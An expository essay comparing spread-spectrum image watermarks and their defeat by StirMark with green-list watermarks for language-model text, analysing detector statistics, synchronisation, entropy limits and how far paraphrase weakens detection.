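# Do the failures of image watermarks predict the failure of text watermarks under paraphrase?

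## Two kinds of watermark and the inference from one to the other

A digital watermark is a hidden statistical signal placed in an image, recording or text so that a detector can later recognise where the item came from. The word comes from papermaking. Hartung and Kutter (1999), in *Multimedia Watermarking Techniques*, date the oldest watermarked sheet in the archives to 1292 in Fabriano, Italy, where some forty mills were competing and buyers had trouble telling whose paper they held. Digital watermarks appeared in the early 1990s, and at first most of the interest came from owners of pictures, music and films who wanted to trace unauthorised copies. With generative AI, a company can also mark text or pictures as its model produces them, and a school or publisher can check for the mark later.

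The alternative to watermarking is to search finished work for unintended signs that a model produced it. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK* that these signs fade as models improve, and that OpenAI withdrew its own classifier of AI-written text because of its low accuracy. A watermark is added deliberately, so detecting it does not depend on flaws in the model's output.

*Information Hiding* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1999) describes StirMark, a free program from November 1997 that bends, stretches and shifts a picture by amounts a viewer can hardly see. Many image watermarks of the time did not survive it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a text watermark that nudges a language model's choice of words. Paraphrase (rewording that keeps the meaning) weakens watermarks of this kind. Did the failure of image watermarks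 give good reason to expect that text watermarks would fail under paraphrase?

### Keys and detectors

A marking procedure takes an item and a key and returns a slightly altered item. The key is a secret number, usually the seed of a random number generator. Anyone who holds it can regenerate the mark's exact pattern, which looks like noise to everyone else. Designers normally assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the key, a rule Auguste Kerckhoffs laid down for ciphers in 1883.

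The pattern can be very faint because the detector adds up many small pieces of evidence. A typical image scheme raises or lowers thousands of pixels or frequency components by a tiny amount each, and the detector measures how closely the whole picture matches the secret pattern. Designers borrowed the idea from spread-spectrum radio, a military technique that, as Petitcolas and colleagues note, can recover signals more than a hundred times weaker than the noise around them. Because the signal is spread across the picture, a fragment is often enough to detect the mark, though a larger fragment gives a more certain result.

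Some detectors have access to the unmarked original. They can subtract the picture, which otherwise interferes with the mark, and can detect and reverse a rotation of a degree or two, a step known as registration. Hartung and Kutter therefore regard detection with the original as usually more robust. However, it is of little use to a program that searches the web for unknown copies. A "blind" detector uses only the key and the received item.

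The best-known image watermark of the 1990s, by Ingemar Cox and colleagues, needs the original picture for detection. The text detector of Kirchenbauer and colleagues needs neither the original text nor the language model. An AI company could in principle keep a copy of everything its model writes, but Zhao and colleagues object that such a record would take a lot of storage, expose private conversations, and be unable to cover open-source models, which run outside the company's control. So a test in which an image detector recovers the watermark after the altered picture is aligned with the original measures something different from a test in which a text detector fails without the original text.

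### How a language model picks the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 or more. At each step the model uses the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities or, in some settings, picks the most likely one. After "The soup was", the model might give "hot" a probability of 20 per cent, "cold" 12 per cent and "delicious" 10 per cent, with the rest spread across thousands of other tokens.

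The kind of text watermark discussed here biases that draw. At each position, the key and the preceding words select a new subset of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the program makes the tokens on it slightly more likely. A reader sees ordinary prose, but a detector with the key can reconstruct each green list and count how many tokens were on the list for their position.

A passage can carry more watermark signal when there are more plausible next words to choose from. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", and after "The quick brown fox" the rest of the sentence is nearly fixed. Computer code and memorised passages also leave few choices, so they can carry little signal. Images have a milder form of this problem in large areas of flat colour, where even a small change may be visible.

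### Reading a detector's score

If the green list always covers a quarter of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 36 tokens should contain about 9 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. Kirchenbauer and colleagues print a marked sample of this length that contains 28. Its z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its count exceeds the count expected in unmarked text, is more than 7. Unmarked text would reach such a count by chance roughly six times in a hundred trillion.

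Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold and flags every item that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that the detector flags, and the true positive rate is the share of marked items that it flags. In theory, a threshold of 4 gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. A higher threshold flags fewer unmarked texts but misses more marked ones. On about 500 generated texts of 200 tokens each, all unaltered, a weak version of the watermark had a true positive rate of 77 per cent at a threshold of 4 and 50 per cent at a threshold of 5, whereas a stronger version stayed near 98 per cent at both. A few hundred samples are too few to confirm a false positive rate as low as 3 in 100,000, so that figure rests on the mathematics.

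Many papers report the AUC instead of a true positive rate and a false positive rate. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen marked item above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It covers every possible threshold, including ones at which the detector would wrongly flag a fifth of human-written texts. A detector can therefore have a fairly high AUC and still catch few marked texts at any false positive rate a university would accept. When both figures are available, the true positive rate at a low, stated false positive rate is a better measure of whether a watermark still works.

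When watermarked documents are rare, even a detector with good true and false positive rates can be wrong about many of the documents it flags. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with a million documents, one in a thousand of them watermarked. A detector with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent flags 900 watermarked documents and 999 unmarked ones, so only 47.4 per cent of its flags are correct. This pushes operators towards strict thresholds, so paraphrase doesn't have to weaken a watermark as much before the detector misses it.

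### Attacks, and why the inference tempts

Watermarked items change before they reach a detector. Some changes are innocent, such as printing, editing or conversion to another format, and others are attacks meant to destroy the mark.

The usual threat to an image watermark is compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail that the eye does not miss. The other main threat is distortion, which may change pixel values, as blurring and added noise do, or move the pixels, as a slight rotation or stretch does. Watermarks detected by summing faint evidence cope well with changed values but less well with moved pixels, because the detector has to match each part of the picture with the right part of its secret pattern, which engineers call synchronisation. Petitcolas and colleagues observe that spread-spectrum signals withstand noise very well but do not survive timing errors, which in a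 picture are errors of position.

The counterpart for text is rewording, which can mean replacing a word with a synonym, recasting a sentence, or having a second language model rewrite the whole text. Translation and summary are related methods. During the First World War, a censor used rewording against a suspected code, changing a cable from "Father is dead" to "Father is deceased". The change kept the meaning but destroyed the code, and the reply asked whether Father was dead or deceased. Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded paraphrase by hand from the threats they meant to resist because it takes so much human labour. They did test word replacement by a model, which avoids that labour.

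Image and text watermarks are similar enough that people reason from one to the other. Both are faint and depend on a secret key, and both detectors add up weak evidence until chance becomes an implausible explanation. Hartung and Kutter wrote that the basic requirements of watermarking "apply to all media". Petitcolas and colleagues asked that a robust mark survive every attack that does not degrade the perceived quality of the work, a definition that fits an essay as well as a photograph.

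They also argued more generally from StirMark that, given a particular marking scheme, one can invent a distortion that prevents detection without making the work worse, though they left open whether any scheme escapes this. Applied to text, that seems to predict the paraphrase attack. Later surveys also discuss the media together. *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (2025) reviews text, visual and audio marks in one framework, and *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) treats text marks as a development of older digital watermarks.

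This does little to settle whether the failures of image watermarks predict those of text watermarks. The two kinds can share a definition of success and still fail in different ways. The lesson from StirMark is also generalised from image and audio schemes. StirMark works by shifting parts of an image by a fraction of a pixel, and text has no equivalent operation because words are discrete.

### Early views of text as a medium

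Researchers in the 1990s noticed this difference and mostly thought it made text harder to mark. Petitcolas and colleagues wrote that copyright marks were mainly used in what they called analogue objects, meaning sounds and pictures, because these leave considerable room for small errors. Nobody will notice if a grey pixel changes from level 130 to level 131 out of 256, but there is no comparably small change to the word "not". Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that people had long thought digital text hard to mark because of "its discrete nature", citing *Information hiding techniques for steganography and digital watermarking* (1999), a book edited by Katzenbeisser and Petitcolas. They add that continuous data are generally considered easier.

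One way around the problem was to leave the words unchanged and mark their layout instead. Jack Brassil and colleagues shifted lines of type up or down by a three-hundredth of an inch, too little for most readers to notice, and the marks could still be detected after ten generations of photocopying. Retyping the document removes them completely, which is why Hartung and Kutter called formatted text "probably the medium where watermarking methods can be defeated most easily". They argued that such marks are still worthwhile if removing them costs more than buying the right to copy. They explicitly excluded methods that hide information in the wording, so their judgement is about fonts and spacing and does not predict how text watermarks fare under paraphrase.

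Others did put the mark in the wording itself. Winstein (1998), in *Lexical Steganography*, hid messages in the choice of words, and in 2001 Mikhail Atallah and colleagues proposed hiding a mark in the grammatical structure of sentences. Their proposal already had a secret key, a detector that didn't need the original text, and a false positive rate that halved with each bit added to the mark. According to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the strong marks of that period noticeably damaged the prose because the language tools available were too inflexible to offer good alternatives.

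Early pessimism about text watermarks was largely about finding somewhere to put a mark. Modern language models have removed much of that obstacle, since at each step they supply a list of acceptable next words with a probability for each. Whether a mark in the wording would survive a determined paraphraser is a different question, and the discreteness of text both helps and hurts the mark. An attacker can't shift text imperceptibly, as StirMark does with images, but replacing a word changes it completely.

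### Three meanings of "predicts"

The claim that the failure of image watermarks predicts the failure of text watermarks may be about the outcome, the mechanism or the remedy.

The claim about outcome is that text watermarks will fail too. To test it, one can fix the false positive rate, have watermarked texts of a stated length paraphrased so that readers accept the result as the same content, and compare the true positive rate before and after. A collapse at the lengths people actually write would support the claim, and a rate that held up would count against it. Paraphrase may well cause only a partial loss that longer texts can offset, in which case "fails" has to be defined for a particular length. The failures of image watermarks may also add no evidence, since perhaps any faint signal weakens when enough of its carrier is changed, which was clear without StirMark. They would be more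 informative if they also helped predict which text watermark designs would break first.

A stronger claim is that text watermarks fail by the same mechanism as image watermarks. After a geometric distortion, much of an image watermark may still be present while the detector looks for it in the wrong place. Registration tests for this by aligning the distorted image with the original. If the detection score recovers, the failure was due to lost synchronisation. One can run the same test on a paraphrased text by giving the detector the original wording to align it with. If the score recovers, the mechanism is shared. If the words that carried the signal are gone, alignment can't restore them, and the paraphrase is better compared to image attacks that erase the signal.

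The claim a designer would care about most is that whatever repaired image marks will repair text marks. Liang and colleagues suggest that text marking can borrow from the older techniques. One repair for images was to put the mark in features that survive rotation and scaling, and the natural equivalent for text is to put it in features that survive rewording, which means something close to the meaning. Petitcolas and colleagues describe an early relative of this idea, a story whose sequence of towns spells out the message, so that a censor can block the story but can hardly edit the message out. Phan and colleagues list current schemes that choose whole sentences by their meaning, which takes extra computation.

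Such a scheme supports the claim about remedy if it survives the same paraphraser better than a word-level mark does, at the same false positive rate and text quality, even when the attacker knows the design. It counts against the claim if the advantage disappears under those conditions, or if the repairs that work for text have no precedent in image watermarking.

The outcome, the mechanism and the remedy may not all carry over from images to text. Text watermarks could fail as image watermarks did, but through erasure rather than misalignment. A remedy borrowed from images might still work in that case, since a watermark in the meaning could survive the loss of particular words. A shared mechanism would make a shared remedy more likely but wouldn't guarantee it, because a remedy also needs some feature of the medium that the attack leaves unchanged, and images and text may differ in which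 such features they have.

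## What the designs have in common and where they differ

Ingemar Cox and his co-inventors applied for a patent on their image watermark in September 1995, almost three decades before the green-list watermark for text appeared. The detectors for the two watermarks compute nearly the same statistic. The designs differ more in how the detector matches each piece of evidence with the secret pattern, and in what an attacker can change without ruining the image or text.

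### The Cox watermark, step by step

One can describe a photograph pixel by pixel, or as a sum of wave patterns that range from broad gradients of light and dark to fine ripples. A frequency transform, such as the discrete cosine transform used in JPEG compression, converts the pixel values into one number for each wave pattern. This number, called a coefficient, measures how much of that pattern the picture contains. In most photographs the largest coefficients belong to the broad patterns.

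The US patent, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data* (2001), sets out the method. The program transforms the whole image, ignores the coefficient for average brightness, and selects the largest of the others, for instance 1,000 of them. For each one it draws a random number w from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so nearly all of these numbers lie between −3 and 3. The list of numbers, W, is the watermark, and the owner keeps it secret. Each selected coefficient x then becomes

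x′ = x(1 + a w)

where a sets the strength. With a at 0.1, a coefficient of 500 rises to 560 if its w is 1.2 and falls to 475 if its w is −0.5. The program then converts the coefficients back into pixels.

To look for the mark, the detector transforms the received picture, reads the coefficients at the same 1,000 places, subtracts those of the original picture, and divides out the scaling. This leaves a list W*, which is W plus whatever damage the picture has suffered. The score is

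sim(W, W*) = W·W* / √(W*·W*)

where W·W* means multiplying each number in W by its partner in W* and adding up the products. If whoever made the received picture had no access to W, the score behaves like a draw from the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. It is therefore already a z-score. A score above 5 would occur by chance about three times in ten million. An owner who has a thousand different watermarks on file and tests for all of them has a thousand chances of a false match, and needs a higher threshold.

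That guarantee depends only on W being independent of W*, so the detector can clean up W* before computing the score. Cox and his colleagues did this for a picture that had been printed, photocopied and scanned. They subtracted the average of W* from each of its numbers and kept only the signs, which raised the score well above chance.

Several earlier schemes hid their marks where nobody would notice a change, such as in the last binary digits of sound samples. An attacker can erase such a mark by randomizing those digits, and nobody will notice the change. Filtering and compression also tend to discard fine detail. Cox and his co-inventors therefore put their mark in what they called perceptually significant components, which a picture cannot lose without looking worse.

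Viewers are also most likely to notice the mark there. Multiplying by x helps, assuming that a large coefficient can change more than a small one before viewers notice. Spreading the mark over many coefficients helps more. When n coefficients all carry the mark, their agreement with W adds up in proportion to n, whereas random noise adds up only in proportion to √n. With four times as many coefficients, the designer can therefore halve the change to each one and keep the same resistance to noise.

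An attacker who doesn't have W has to add noise to every coefficient that might carry the mark. With 1,000 marked coefficients, the noise has to be about six times as strong as the mark to bring the average score down to 5. If the mark changes coefficients by about a tenth, the noise would change the picture's main components by around 60 per cent, which would be easy to see.

### The green-list watermark, step by step

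*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a general form of the green-list method with four settings. These are the context width h (the number of preceding tokens that decide which tokens are green), the function that turns those tokens into a seed for a random number generator, the green fraction g (the share of the vocabulary on each green list) and the bias d. Most of the paper's experiments use a context width of 1, a green fraction of 0.25 and a bias of 2.

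After the language model computes its raw scores, the program uses the last h tokens and the key to seed a random number generator, which picks a fraction g of the vocabulary as the green list for that position. The program then adds d to the raw score of every green token, converts all the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token.

Adding 2 to a token's raw score multiplies its weight by e², about 7.4. If the green tokens together had a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, or odds of 1 to 3, adding 2 to each of their scores raises the odds to 7.4 to 3, or a 71 per cent chance.

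The detector rebuilds the green lists in the same way and counts how many of the T tokens were green. The z-score is

z = (green count − gT) / √(g(1 − g)T)

where the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text.

### The shared arithmetic

Suppose an image detector reads 1,000 coefficients and finds a correlation of 0.5 between W and W*. The correlation falls to that level when the noise is about 1.7 times as strong as the mark. The length of W is close to √1,000, or 31.6, so the score is about 0.5 × 31.6 = 15.8. Now suppose that 120 of the 200 tokens in a text are green, with g at 0.25. The expected number by chance is 50, with a standard deviation of 6.12, so z is (120 − 50) / 6.12, or about 11.4.

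Both scores equal the square root of the number of marked places times the average strength of the evidence at each place. That strength is the correlation, 0.5, for the image and (0.60 − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.81, for the text. The text has stronger evidence at each place but only a fifth as many marked places. A 256-by-256 image has 65,536 coefficients that could be marked, while a 200-token text has at most 200 places.

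It follows that an alteration which halves the strength at each place halves the score, and that the detector then needs four times as many places to get back to where it was. In their reliability study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the number of tokens needed to reach a chosen z-score when green tokens are a fraction ε more common than chance:

T = z²(1 − g) / (ε² g)

With g at 0.25 and a threshold of 4, the detector needs 48 / ε² tokens. A text in which 60 per cent of tokens are green reaches the threshold after about 25 tokens. If rewording lowers the green share to 40 per cent, the detector needs about 133 tokens, and at 30 per cent it needs 1,200. So rewording that hides the mark in a short answer may leave it detectable in a long report.

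A test of a recent watermark for computer programs shows the same effect. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, hide a 24-bit identifier in a Python program's variable names and in choices between equivalent forms, such as a < b and b > a. The detector decides each bit of the encoded identifier by a majority vote among the places in the program that carry it. When they corrupted a tenth of these places at random, the detector recovered the identifier from 94.1 per cent of the largest files, which had about 4.3 marked places per bit, but from only 9.8 per cent of the smallest, which had about 0.7.

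The designs differ more in the assumptions behind their false positive rates. Cox's score uses secret numbers that are random and independent, so its false positive rate holds however regular the received picture is. The green-list formula also assumes that each token is an independent trial. If the key happens to make "Obama" green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each such pair only once. They note that a wider context also helps, because longer sequences of words repeat less often.

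### Detection with and without the original

Subtracting the original picture greatly increases the score. If the mark at each coefficient were a tenth as large as the picture's own contribution, the correlation between the received coefficients and W would be only about 0.1 without subtraction. An undamaged picture with 1,000 marked coefficients would then score about 3, compared with about 31.6 when the original is subtracted.

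*Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data* requires someone to match at least four or nine points by hand to register an altered picture with the original. This can reverse a rotation, a shift or a uniform stretch. In one of the patent's tests, the experimenters cut the picture down to its central quarter and filled in the missing three quarters from the unmarked original before running the detector. In another, they shrank the picture to half its size and enlarged it again. Both tests show that the mark can survive losing a great deal of data, but they are little evidence that a detector could find the mark in a cropped or shrunken copy unaided. A few matched points are also too few to undo the bending StirMark applies, which moves each part of the picture by a slightly different amount.

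The text detector has no original to subtract, because a model that marks a text as it writes never produces an unmarked version. Ordinary word choice interferes with detection as the picture does for an image mark. It lands on the green list a quarter of the time by chance and causes the standard deviation of 6.12 in the example above. The mark can still be detected because it is so strong, raising the share of green tokens from 25 to 60 per cent in the worked example. Changing pixels on that scale would make an image mark visible. Readers don't notice the text mark because they see one acceptable word and never learn which others the model might have used.

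Some image watermarks can be detected without the original picture, and one of them, Patchwork, is closer to the green list than Cox's design is. Patchwork, which Bender and colleagues published in 1995, picks n random pairs of points, then brightens one point in each pair by one unit and darkens the other by one. In the marked picture, the differences between the paired points should add up to about 2n more than they otherwise would. A detector with the key adds up these differences, much as the text detector counts green tokens. Cox and his co-inventors objected that Patchwork might not survive random changes of one brightness unit and could be extremely sensitive to stretching and rotation. The first weakness comes from the faintness of the mark, and the second from tying each piece of the pattern to a fixed place in the picture, which Cox's design also does.

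### Marks tied to position and marks tied to neighbouring words

In Cox's design, each number in W belongs to one selected coefficient. Shifting or rotating the picture changes what each coefficient measures, so the detector compares the numbers in W with the wrong values. In the green-list design, the detector finds each token's green list from the words just before it, rather than from its position in the text. Those words usually move with the token when someone edits an earlier paragraph, so the detector can still find the right list.

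Suppose an editor deletes every 20th token from the 200-token text, starting with the 10th. Under a hypothetical watermark tied to position, the key fixes one green list for the first token, another for the second, and so on. The first nine tokens still match their lists, but the other 181 have moved at least one place and are checked against the wrong lists, so they are green only a quarter of the time. The average green count is about 51 out of 190, compared with 47.5 by chance. This lowers z from 11.4 to 0.5, so the watermark is no longer detectable even though 95 per cent of the text remains.

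With a context width of 1, each deletion spoils only the next token, which now has a different token before it. The other 180 tokens still match their lists, and z is 10.6. With a context width of 4, each deletion spoils four tokens, and z is 8.8.

Replacing words has a different effect, since it leaves the positions unchanged. If an attacker who does not know the key replaces 60 of the 200 tokens at random places, the other 140 still count in the position-based scheme, and z is 8.0. In a context-based scheme, a token counts only if it and all the tokens that determine its green list survive. About 98 tokens meet this condition with a context width of 1, and about 34 with a width of 4. The table gives the average scores, including those for a single green list that never changes.

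| How the detector finds the green list | Unaltered | Ten tokens deleted | Sixty tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position in the text | 11.4 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| From one preceding token | 11.4 | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| From four preceding tokens | 11.4 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| One fixed list for every position | 11.4 | 11.1 | 8.0 |

With a context width of 4, 140 of the original tokens remain after the replacements, but the detector checks about 106 of them against the wrong list. Most of the loss comes from failed synchronisation, much as it does when an image is stretched, and a detector that had the original wording could use it to rebuild the lists and bring the score back to about 8.0. With a width of 1, the detector misreads only 42 of the remaining tokens, so most of the loss comes from the 60 replaced tokens. Whether text watermarks fail by the same mechanism as image watermarks depends partly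 on the context width. Real paraphrasers also tend to leave some phrases whole while rewriting others completely, which preserves more wide contexts than random replacement does.

A trick that Riley Goodside demonstrated on ChatGPT in December 2022 isolates the synchronisation problem. The user asks the model to write an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. If a green-list watermark with a context width of 1 had been active, the model would have chosen each word from a list determined by the emoji before it. After the deletion, the detector would compute each list from the preceding word and get the wrong list. The score would drop to chance even though all the marked words were still present and in order. Putting the emojis back would restore the score, just as registration does for a distorted image. The trick works only if the user can instruct the model before it writes,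 so it doesn't help someone paraphrase a finished text.

A fixed list needs no synchronisation and does at least as well as the others in every column of the table. But it is hard to keep secret, because it favours the same words everywhere and anyone with enough marked text can work out which. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to submit about V^(1+h) tokens to the detector to reconstruct every list, where V is the vocabulary size and h is the context width. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula gives 2.5 billion tokens at a context width of 1, but only 50,000 for a fixed list. They propose a compromise in which a secret rule picks just one of the h preceding tokens to determine each list. Changing one token then has a 1/h chance of disturbing each of the next h lists, so on average it disturbs one later list instead of h.

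Cox's approach could not easily use a context. The seeding function gives completely different lists for different inputs, so the detector has to recover exactly the same neighbours that the model used. This is realistic for words, because a copied "soup" is still "soup", although a new line break or a misspelling can change how the software divides a word into tokens. It is much less realistic for pixels, because mild compression can turn a grey level of 130 into 131, which would completely change everything derived from it. The discreteness of text, which made it look hard to mark in the 1990s, makes this protection against insertions and deletions possible.

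Some marks in written material lack that protection. Choi and colleagues number the marked places in a program in order of appearance and use a secret shuffle to assign each one to a bit of the encoded identifier. They acknowledge that inserting code that does nothing may shift the numbering. The seventeen attacks in their main evaluation rename variables, rewrite one kind of expression or flip individual choices, so none of them tests such a shift. In principle, a position-based detector could try several offsets for each stretch of text and keep the best match. In the example above, each stretch between deletions is 19 tokens long and would score about 3.5 at its correct offset. This would require a higher threshold, since every extra offset is another chance of a false match.

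### Entropy as a limit on marking text

Both designs make larger changes where the image or text can tolerate them. Cox's multiplication by x changes large coefficients more than small ones. The bias d has a large effect when many tokens are about equally likely and almost none when one token is nearly certain. Suppose "Obama" has a 99 per cent chance of following "Barack", and g and d are 0.25 and 2. When "Obama" is off the green list, the program has only about a 2 per cent chance of picking a green token instead. Averaged over all possible lists, the token at that position is green about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent in unmarked text, so it gives the detector almost no evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also analyse a "hard" version that forbids every token off the list. It marks even predictable passages, but it sometimes rules out "Obama" after "Barack".

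The usual word for this freedom of choice is entropy. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a variant they call spike entropy, defined for a list of probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on as

S = Σ pₖ / (1 + m pₖ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and m is a constant computed from g and d. S is lowest when one token is certain and approaches 1 when the probability is spread over very many tokens. Writing A for eᵈ, they prove that a marked text of T tokens with average spike entropy S contains on average at least

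g A T S / (1 + (A − 1)g)

green tokens. With g at 0.5 and d at 2, the constant m is about 0.76 and the lowest possible S is about 0.57. At that value the formula gives exactly half of T, the count expected in unmarked text. So the theorem promises no signal at all in a text whose every word was certain. Their 200-token news passages had an average S of 0.807, for which the formula gives at least 142 green tokens. The measured average was 159.5.

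Z-scores varied a great deal between passages even before any paraphrasing. A continuation of an obituary of one of the Bee Gees had a spike entropy of 0.68 and a z-score of 12.7. A hockey report full of dates and statistics had a spike entropy of 0.62 and a z-score of only 2.4. In a sports interview with a spike entropy of 0.58, the model reproduced a published quotation word for word despite the bias, and the z-score was −1.1. When the experimenters set aside the quarter of passages with the lowest spike entropy, the detector found the mark in all 375 that remained. A test of paraphrase therefore has to report the score before the attack as well, because otherwise marks that were always too weak to detect will look like marks the paraphraser removed.

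Some watermarking schemes for program code do not bias predictable tokens. Choi and colleagues describe one that applies the bias only at high-entropy positions, and a refinement that also skips tokens the syntax depends on.

### Do texts have perceptually significant components?

Cox and his co-inventors listed among the properties of a good watermark that a single method should work for every medium they considered. Those media did not include ordinary text. Their patent defines its material as sound, images, video and combinations of these, and adds that the terms are "not intended to refer to ASCII representations of text", meaning text stored as a numeric code for each character. The definition does cover text represented as an image, such as a scanned page. *Method and system for inserting a spread spectrum watermark into multimedia data* (Cox, Kilian and Shamoon, 2006), the European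 version of the patent, repeats the exclusion.

The definition sets the patent's legal scope, and the inventors gave no reason for it, so it is weak evidence about whether text can be marked. Text does pose an obvious technical obstacle, though, because the design needs numbers that can change by a few per cent without anyone noticing. In ASCII, changing "c" (99) to "b" (98) is a change of about one per cent, and it turns "cat" into "bat".

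A text watermark could still follow the principle by using features that an attacker cannot change without spoiling the text. The green-list design does nearly the opposite. It marks the text mostly where several words would do, which is also where a paraphraser is free to choose a different word. Names, figures and technical terms are much safer from a paraphraser, but they carry little of the mark because the model has little freedom there either. A photograph can tolerate a 10 per cent change in a coefficient but be ruined by a 60 per cent change in the same one. A word cannot be changed by degrees in this way, so a paraphraser who swaps one synonym for another makes a change of the same size as the watermark did.

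The difficulty of the attack therefore depends on the share of words the attacker must replace, rather than on the visible damage. In the earlier example, 120 of the text's 200 tokens are green. If an attacker who does not know the key replaces tokens at random, the average score drops below 4 after about 65 per cent of them have been replaced with a fixed green list, about 41 per cent with a context width of 1, and about 19 per cent with a context width of 4. All of these figures are higher for a longer text. A language model can easily replace that many words, and the result may read as well as the original. The greatest strength of Cox's design, its resistance to noise, relied on the noise visibly damaging the image.

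Choi and colleagues prove that their watermark is lost, except by chance, when someone regenerates a program using only its behaviour, meaning the output it gives for each input. The watermark changes variable names and equivalent expressions but never the behaviour, so the regenerated program comes out the same whether or not the original was marked. The detector then has about a one in 17 million chance of recovering the identifier. The same reasoning would apply to an essay if a paraphraser worked from its meaning alone. In practice a paraphraser reads the actual sentences and may reuse parts of them, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out in their reliability study that any phrase or long word carried over keeps some of the mark. The theorem therefore describes the worst case for marks in the wording, and only experiments can measure how far real paraphrasers fall short of it.

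The closest counterpart in text to Cox's significant components may be the choice of what to say. For a model asked to suggest a soup, lentil and leek are both acceptable answers, but someone who paraphrases the answer has to keep the soup the model chose. Cox looked for this kind of freedom, which the model has and the paraphraser lacks, in the large coefficients. Watermarks keyed to the meaning of sentences try to use it, but a text contains far fewer such choices than words. If each 20-token sentence offers one choice, and each choice provides as much evidence as a token in the example of 120 green tokens out of 200, the detector needs about 25 sentences, or 500 tokens, to reach a z-score of 4, compared with about 25 tokens for the word-level mark.

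## What tests on image watermarks found

### The trials by Cox and colleagues

JPEG software has a quality setting that runs up to 100, and lower settings discard more detail. According to *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, Cox's detector still found the mark at a setting of 5, whereas a scheme by Koch, Rindfrey and Zhao worked only down to about 50. The detector also found the mark after the image was printed, photocopied and scanned, even though the scan had a noticeable pattern of fine noise.

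Cox and his co-inventors also tested attacks by other users of the same system. They put five different marks into one picture, one after another, and all five stood out when the detector tested the picture for 1,000 marks. They then averaged five copies that each carried a different mark, as five colluding buyers might, and concluded that this did not defeat the detector either.

None of the trials deliberately rotated, sheared or bent the picture. The inventors relied on manual registration to handle rotation and shifting, so their claim of geometric robustness applies only when the owner has the original and aligns the copy with it.

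### What StirMark does

Markus Kuhn wrote the first version of StirMark, a program that imitates the effects of printing a picture on a good printer and then scanning it with a good scanner (Kuhn 1997). By default it moves the corners inwards by up to 2 per cent of the picture's shorter side, or about 10 pixels in a picture 512 pixels square, and shifts the rest of the picture to match. It then computes new pixel values for the displaced picture and adds a smooth error of at most 1.5 brightness levels out of 255. A viewer who sees only the result will hardly notice the changes. Kuhn meant the program as a minimum test and considered any watermark it destroyed unacceptably easy to break.

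The idea grew out of an attack on sound recordings. In *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998) cut a recording into pieces of about 500 samples and deleted or duplicated one sample in each. Listeners could barely hear the change, but a detector that looked for the mark at numbered samples soon read the wrong ones. They did the same to a picture marked by SysCoP, a commercial program, deleting some columns of pixels and duplicating others to keep the width the same. SysCoP's own software found a valid watermark before the change and none afterwards. The equivalent attack on text is to delete every 20th token when the watermark depends on position.

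A later version of StirMark also bends the picture, most strongly at the centre and hardly at all at the borders, and adds small irregular ripples. Petitcolas and colleagues followed these distortions with moderate JPEG compression to make them more effective. Their paper lists seven systems that at least one of their attacks defeated or weakened. The seven included PictureMarc, a Digimarc product that came with Adobe Photoshop and Corel Draw, as well as SysCoP, SureSign and Cox's design. They wrote that many serious schemes could survive rotation, resizing or compression but "would not cope with combinations of them".

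### What a score of 3.74 means

To test Cox's design, they used a photograph of King's College Chapel in Cambridge, with 1,000 marked coefficients and a strength of 0.1. The detector's score fell from 21.08 to 3.74 after StirMark, a score they describe as well below the decision threshold.

StirMark had pushed the mark below the detection threshold without erasing it. A picture unrelated to the mark would reach 3.74 only about once in 11,000 trials, so an owner who tested one suspicious picture for one watermark would have good reason to think that the mark was there. The same score would not be enough for an owner who tested the picture for 1,000 watermarks, because there would be about a 9 per cent chance that at least one of them reached 3.74 by accident. That is why the usual threshold is 5 or higher.

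Cox and his co-inventors reasoned that an attacker who added enough noise to hide the mark would ruin the picture. In their design, a score of 3.74 from 1,000 coefficients implies that the errors in the extracted mark were about eight times as large as the mark. The mark's strength was 0.1, so the coefficients must have been off by roughly 80 per cent of their own size, although a few very large errors could account for much of that average. Random noise that large would be obvious, but the picture still looked fine after StirMark because a small displacement changes many coefficients in a coordinated way that viewers tolerate.

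Having the original picture did not help, because the detector subtracted it without aligning it first. Suppose a coefficient of 500 carries a mark value of 1.2 at a strength of 0.1. Marking raises the coefficient to 560, and a slight displacement of the picture then lowers it to 400. The detector divides the relative change from 500 to 400, which is −0.2, by the strength and gets −2.0 instead of 1.2. Most of that error comes from the picture itself, which no longer cancels out.

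Petitcolas and colleagues report no attempt to align the picture before running the detector, although Cox's patent prescribes this step. Nor do they mention the clean-up steps that had worked on the photocopied picture. The simplest version of StirMark moves only the corners and shifts every other point by a fixed formula, so four matched points would in principle be enough to undo it, but they would not undo the bending in other versions. The experiment shows that Cox's detector fails when nobody aligns the picture, but not how much of the score careful alignment would have restored.

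The result also comes from a single run on one photograph. StirMark draws its distortions at random, and Kuhn advised testers to repeat each trial with different random seeds, suggesting a hundred. Even when the distortion stays the same, the score varies by about 1 from one random watermark to another.

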